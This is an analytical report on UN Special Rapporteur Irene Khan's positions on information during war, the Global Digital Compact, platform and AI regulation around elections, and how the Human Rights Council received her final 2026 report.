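The Compact differs most sharply from Khan's work on the subject of war. In 2022, Khan called access to reliable information a "survival right". Civilians in a war need to know where the fighting is, which roads are safe and whether a hospital is open. She gave the example of people trying to leave Mariupol in Ukraine, who needed accurate news of humanitarian corridors. In Ethiopia, civilians said the lack of reliable information had turned their lives "upside down".

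International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, permits "ruses of war", such as misleading an enemy army about where an attack will come. Human rights law still applies during conflict and protects civilians' access to information. Khan thought digital technology had exposed a gap between the two, since a false report meant for enemy soldiers now also reaches civilians and may send them towards the fighting. She wanted the two bodies of law applied together, and the limits on ruses reinterpreted to protect civilians.

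The drafts of the Compact moved towards this position and then away from it. The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, in May 2024, based digital cooperation on the UN Charter and human rights law. The June revision added international humanitarian law. In July the drafters removed it, and the third revision restricted all the commitments to "the non-military domain". Governments kept that restriction in the final text. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, reports that governments had clashed over the military use of technology.

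There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Governments discuss autonomous weapons and military cyber operations in other UN forums, and a dispute over either could have sunk an agreement that also deals with connecting schools. But the Compact does not explain where the military domain begins. If the domain covers only weapons and military systems, the restriction changes little for civilians. But an army might order a telephone company to cut off a besieged city. Although the company and its customers are civilian, the government could argue that the order and its purpose are military, so its promise to refrain from shutdowns does not apply. Khan thought people most needed the network in such situations.

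The government would still have to justify the shutdown under human rights law, which continues to apply in wartime. Khan considered total information blackouts enforced by severe punishment unlawful even in a state of emergency. The restriction therefore removes no existing right, but it leaves campaigners without a recent commitment they could cite.

It also makes the Compact less useful for Khan's wartime demands on companies. She wanted platforms to prepare policies for conflicts in advance and employ moderators who knew the local languages. She found that they had done much more about Ukraine than about other wars. She also asked them to preserve possible evidence of war crimes, because some had deleted violent footage under their ordinary rules without keeping a copy. Because platforms are civilian businesses, the Compact's general requests to companies arguably still apply to them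 in a war, but none is this specific.

### Civil society and the July draft

The dispute over the July revision was partly about secrecy. The drafters had published the earlier revisions, but this one was not public when governments broke the silence procedure. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), organisations that had followed the negotiations from the start and advised on the agreement for two years objected to this and raised human rights concerns about the text. ARTICLE 19 (2024) had told a consultation in March that the Compact must emphasise freedom of expression, assembly and privacy.

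The final text did not undo the July changes on war. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation also concluded that the human rights wording had become vaguer between the zero draft and adoption, and noted that Russia and China have often tried to weaken such wording in UN resolutions. The drafts offer a small example of this vagueness. In May the drafters wanted to govern technology in ways that put "humans and their development at the centre". By June they had put "sustainable development" at the centre instead, and from July the text referred only to advancing sustainable development and human rights. Each version still mentions the full enjoyment of human rights, so the change is one of emphasis.

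Civil society groups nevertheless welcomed the result. In a joint statement published as ARTICLE 19's *UN*, they praised the application of human rights law to digital technology and the role given to groups outside government, but asked for more concrete commitments. The person interviewed by CIVICUS Lens called the emphasis on human rights a major victory and singled out the position against shutdowns and unlawful surveillance, but complained that organisations could not tell how the drafters had used their submissions. This makes influence on the Compact hard to trace, because even a detailed written proposal from Khan might have left no visible mark on the drafting process.

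### Putting the Compact into practice

The Compact is not binding, and CEPA expected Russia and Argentina to challenge its implementation. Some of the work predates the Compact, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation points to Giga, a project of two UN agencies to connect every school to the internet. Governments endorsed Giga in the Compact.

The AI commitments required new institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings of the global dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments had limited the AI commitments to the non-military domain, so neither body is an obvious place to pursue Khan's concerns about information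 in war. Governments agreed to review the whole Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

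## Her reports on platforms and AI, 2025 and 2026

Khan's last three thematic reports dealt with the companies and governments that control online speech. The first, in June 2025, was about elections. The second, for the General Assembly that October, covered threats to expression online. The third, in June 2026, was about governing the digital sphere in the age of AI. She wanted governments to regulate how platforms and AI systems work, without telling companies which lawful posts to remove.

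### Elections, June 2025

In *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age* (Khan, 2025), she reviewed the 2024 elections, held in more than 50 countries. She blamed politicians for manipulating information during campaigns and platforms for amplifying it.

The American research group Freedom House told her that government agents and pro-government commentators had spread false or misleading stories in at least 21 countries that year. Access Now counted 12 election-related internet shutdowns, up from 5 in 2023, though the high number of elections may explain part of the rise.

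The largest platforms had been cutting safety staff since 2022. In early 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, replaced professional fact-checkers with "community notes", in which users write the corrections. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, noted that Meta had not followed its own policy of checking the human rights effects first. Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to study political posts. Google, X and Meta reportedly resisted requests from South Africa's Electoral Commission for records of their risk assessments.

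Khan had better evidence on algorithms than in 2021, when she relied on a telecoms company's submission. Before Germany's 2025 election, the campaign group Global Witness found that 78 per cent of the political content TikTok recommended, and 64 per cent on X, supported the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, which was polling below 25 per cent. But a comparison with the polls cannot show how much of this the algorithms caused, because even a feed that picked political posts at random would favour the party if its supporters posted more than everyone else.

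Khan reported that generative AI had interfered with the 2024 elections less than people expected. She worried more about AI that selects what people see, which she thought was affecting their opinions in ways nobody fully understands. She again treated manipulation without consent as a violation of freedom of opinion.

She also changed her definition of disinformation. In a footnote, she cited her 2021 definitions but described disinformation as false or manipulated information that "causes or is intended to cause harm". Under this wording, a person who innocently forwards an invented story spreads disinformation if the story does damage, so intent no longer separates disinformation from misinformation. The new wording also covers people who sell miracle cures without caring about the consequences, whom her earlier definition left out. She did not explain the change. It matters little in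 a report that opposes most criminal penalties, but a government could cite the new wording to defend a law that ignores intent.

Khan asked states to publish voting information in every relevant language, give election commissions enough money and independence to correct false claims, and consider decriminalising libel. She asked platforms to apply the same basic election standards in every country, whatever the size of the market, and to make influencers disclose paid ties to campaigns. She also asked platforms to publish governments' requests to remove posts and to use legal means to resist requests aimed at lawful speech.

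### The October 2025 report and the final report

Khan presented her second report to the General Assembly's Third Committee on 22 October 2025. According to the Order of Malta's *Theresa Bulfon, Diplomatic Trainee, Addressed the Third Committee on Freedom of Expression* (2025), Khan warned that companies racing to dominate new technologies had overlooked both the harm from business models that depend on engagement and the limits of automated moderation. She had explained in the elections report that software makes most moderation decisions and struggles with context, especially outside English, so it deletes lawful political posts.

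She told the committee that many governments were using their influence to silence critics when they should have been holding companies to account. She also criticised certain countries for dismissing limits on hate speech as censorship, which she thought had emboldened authoritarian governments and technology companies. She urged states, particularly in the European Union, to stand firm in holding platforms accountable.

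In her final report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers*, Khan described a "crisis of expression". She attributed it to the growing convergence of state authority and the power of dominant technology companies, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*. CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* reports that she was concerned about states' use of national security laws, surveillance, internet restrictions and digital identification systems.

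She also warned that AI-generated summaries are draining revenue from independent journalism, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Cinemata named in UN Special Rapporteur's final report on freedom of expression*. Readers who get the answer from a summary have less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting, so the newspaper loses advertising or subscription income.

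The United Nations' *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, a transcript of her press conference on 18 June 2026, contains her fullest spoken account of the remedies. She complained that governments promote AI as a driver of economic growth and play down its risks. She wanted them to set up regulators free of political influence, support independent media and prioritise breaking the largest companies' monopoly. She wanted companies to design products with human rights in mind from the start.

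To show how powerful the companies are, Khan said that one of them has more revenue than the GDP of 130 countries, and that one platform has 3 billion monthly users. The revenue comparison exaggerates, because a company's revenue includes the cost of what it buys from other businesses, while GDP leaves such costs out. The number of users gives a better idea of what a national regulator faces.

Khan also wanted more investment in alternative platforms, which she called "green shoots". Her examples included Mastodon, a social network that divides control over moderation among many separately run servers, and Cinemata, a non-profit video site for the Asia-Pacific region that carries no advertising and has people choose the films it features. Cinemata can demonstrate another way of running a platform, but with about 7,200 films it is far too small to reduce the dominance of the existing ones.

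### Rules for systems and rules for speech

Under Khan's approach, a government may require a platform to study the risks its systems create, test them, publish the results and give researchers data, but may not compel it to remove speech that international law protects. Incitement to violence and other illegal speech remain subject to ordinary law and the three-part test.

The advantage of regulating systems is that officials do not have to decide whether a post is true. For example, a regulator does not need to read users' posts to establish that a company carried out no risk assessment before an election.

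Khan called the European Union's Digital Services Act "a promising example of smart regulation, despite some limitations", because it enforces due diligence and does not focus on content. Her main example was Romania, where the courts annulled the December 2024 presidential election over concerns about foreign manipulation through TikTok. The European Commission opened proceedings against the company. Before the rerun in May 2025, TikTok hired Romanian-language experts and improved its labelling of political accounts. Khan took this as a sign that regulation can spur companies to act even before a ruling, though the annulment had also given TikTok strong reasons to do so.

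She was more doubtful about Brazil. After the 2022 election, the electoral court confidentially ordered posts removed and profiles blocked, acting on its own initiative. Khan acknowledged that the judiciary's rules had helped contain anti-democratic groups, but she reported civil society's concern about overreach. Brazil is a difficult case for her because she generally wants courts to decide what is illegal, and a court made these decisions. The secrecy is the more serious problem, because people cannot easily contest an order they don't know about.

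She preferred a South African scheme in which the public reports harmful posts through a portal run by the electoral commission and a non-governmental organisation. Independent experts assess the complaints and recommend what to do. The scheme has a public archive and an appeals process.

Khan applied similar reasoning to bans on social media for children under 16, which Australia had introduced and the United Kingdom had announced. On 2 June 2026, she issued a joint statement on protecting children online with the regional experts on free expression for the Americas, Africa and the OSCE, a European security organisation. She argued at the press conference that a ban deprives children of their main source of information and that governments should compel companies to make their services safe instead. She gave little evidence that bans fail, saying that anyone who has had a teenage child would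 know.

### An election feed and a chatbot

Khan's list of good practices included a chatbot that Argentina's electoral authority launched with Meta's support to answer voters' questions. Suppose a large platform uses AI to rank posts and runs a similar chatbot. Three weeks before a vote, the platform's chatbot gives speakers of a minority language the wrong polling date. A user posts the same wrong date, and an AI-generated video mocking the prime minister reaches a million people. Khan did not discuss this case, but her recommendations suggest how she would judge possible rules for it.

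| Possible rule | Khan's likely view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The platform must test both systems before the campaign, in every language voters use | Accept | She asked for stress tests before elections and investment in local languages |
| The platform must explain how it ranks political posts and let researchers check | Accept | She asked for open algorithms and access to data |
| A regulator may fine a platform that skips these steps | Accept | The regulator must be independent of the government |
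| A court may order the removal of the user's post | Probably accept | In 2021 she allowed for narrow, temporary laws against falsehoods that threaten a vote |
| A minister may order the removal of the video because it is false | Reject | Falsity alone does not justify a restriction |
| Nobody may publish AI-generated material about a candidate | Probably reject | The ban would cover satire and harmless campaign material |
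| The government may block the platform until after the vote | Reject | She considers blocking inherently disproportionate |

The chatbot's own mistake is harder to classify. A chatbot has no right to free expression, so making the company correct the date doesn't restrict anyone's speech. But voters have a right to receive information, and a law requiring the chatbot to describe the government's record in approved terms would violate that right. Many questions fall between these two cases. If a voter asks whether crime has risen under the current government, the answer depends on which crimes and which years the chatbot counts. A rule consistent with Khan's approach would require the company to test such answers and disclose the results, without prescribing what the chatbot says.

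### Whether design rules also control speech

The distinction is less clear than Khan suggests. A ranking system determines how many people see a post, so a law about ranking affects speech even if every post stays online. Khan herself asked platforms to ensure that their algorithms promote accurate electoral information and do not disproportionately amplify "extreme viewpoints", which requires someone to decide which information is accurate and which views are extreme.

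Khan addressed that request to companies, but a regulator that enforces due diligence may have to judge whether a company did enough. A company that fears a fine could then show fewer posts on any divisive subject. A campaigner for leaving a military alliance might lose most of her audience this way. A vague design rule can be worse than a ban in this respect, because she would have no removal order to challenge and might never find out what had happened.

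In Khan's defence, no ranking is neutral. Companies already choose what people see, largely for profit, and without regulation they would keep doing so with little outside scrutiny. Many design rules also treat all opinions alike. For example, a limit on forwarding applies to both true and false messages, and a right to switch off personalised recommendations covers every user.

Her distinction works well for rules like these but badly for a rule that singles out a type of content, even if the rule only reduces reach. A government that wants such a rule should have to satisfy the three-part test, just as it would for a deletion order. Khan came close to this position in 2021 with her condition that such laws suppress only "undue reach". An independent regulator would reduce the risk of political abuse, but it could still define "extreme" too broadly.

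### "Information integrity" and the UN's own texts

Khan mentioned neither the Global Principles nor the Compact in the elections report, although the UN had completed both the year before. She did adopt the Secretariat's phrase "information integrity", which she called "closely connected" to election integrity. She wrote that fair elections need healthy, open information spaces where voters can easily find accurate and independent information. This partly matches both UN definitions of the phrase, the 2023 one about accuracy and the 2024 one about pluralism, but she cited neither. She used the phrase without changing her legal position on falsehood.

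At the 2026 press conference, a reporter asked what hope there was that coalitions of governments could change anything. Khan named several existing groups, including the Freedom Online Coalition and the Internet Governance Forum, and asked for "a much more focused" forum on human rights and new technology, which she evidently thought governments did not yet have. She did not mention the Compact or the UN's forthcoming global dialogue on AI, but her answer was improvised, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thought of them.

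### The Council's response in June 2026

Khan presented her final report to the Human Rights Council on 17 June 2026 and criticised the United States. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026), she objected to "the world's most powerful government" using tariffs and sanctions to dissuade other states from regulating its platforms and AI companies. She said this makes freedom of expression "fodder for geopolitics".

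The American position overlaps with Khan's in one respect. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order announcing the end of "federal censorship" of online platforms, and Khan also recommends that governments stop pressing platforms to delete lawful posts. But she was concerned that the political climate would encourage companies to abandon their safety work too. Using trade pressure to stop other countries from requiring audits or risk assessments is also different from protecting speech at home. An account of the debate published by GICJ, a Geneva human rights organisation, does not record a statement by the United States.

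Most speakers in that account welcomed the report. The EU cited its Digital Services Act and AI Act as examples of the safeguards Khan wanted. In *UN Human Rights Council 62*, the British ambassador, Sanders, praised her as "a principled and authoritative voice". The next day Khan criticised Britain for arresting people who held signs supporting the banned group Palestine Action, and Germany for its harsh treatment of Palestinian and climate activists.

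Türkiye and Russia agreed with Khan about the convergence of states and technology companies but applied the criticism to other countries, although she had criticised both governments. In the elections report, she had cited observers who found that prosecutions, website blocking and the detention of journalists had a severe chilling effect on Türkiye's 2023 elections. She had also described how thousands of Russian public employees spread state propaganda online.

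India objected to what it called persistent biases and argued that states need regulatory tools against cybercrime and child exploitation. Khan's approach leaves room for removing illegal material of that kind. It does not allow a government to order platforms to block hundreds of activists' accounts, as India reportedly did with Facebook, X and Instagram before the 2024 elections. China said the report relied on misinformation, including about Hong Kong's national security law, and warned against using free expression as a pretext to undermine public order.

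Civil society groups were mostly supportive. The Human Rights House Foundation (2026) welcomed Khan's warnings about surveillance, the decline of independent media and "securitised expression". GICJ reports that many organisations backed her call for digital governance centred on human rights, and that several raised concerns about the misuse of AI and opaque moderation.

Khan reacted impatiently, telling reporters that almost all the governments had supported her and that her question to those governments was "what are you going to do about it now?" At the same session, the Council adopted resolutions on freedom of expression and on the role of states in countering disinformation (UN Geneva, 2026).

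### Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez

Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez of Mexico succeeded Khan at the end of her term (Igrek, 2026, *UN Special Rapporteur Raises Concerns Over Artistic Freedom in Germany*). The UN Human Rights Council (2026) had already extended the mandate for three years.

Maldonado Gutiérrez began by drafting a preliminary strategy and sending out a questionnaire. The Association for Progressive Communications answered it on 30 October with its *APC submission to the UN Special Rapporteur*. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include large technology companies and human rights groups, followed on 2 November with a submission, which Anjum (2026) introduced in *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*.

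CADE's *The Global Network Initiative urges UN Special Rapporteur* (2026) lists GNI's priorities as governments' growing powers over data and communications, digital surveillance, AI regulation and public participation in digital policymaking. Khan had worked on most of these subjects, but the list does not include her call to break up the technology companies' monopoly.
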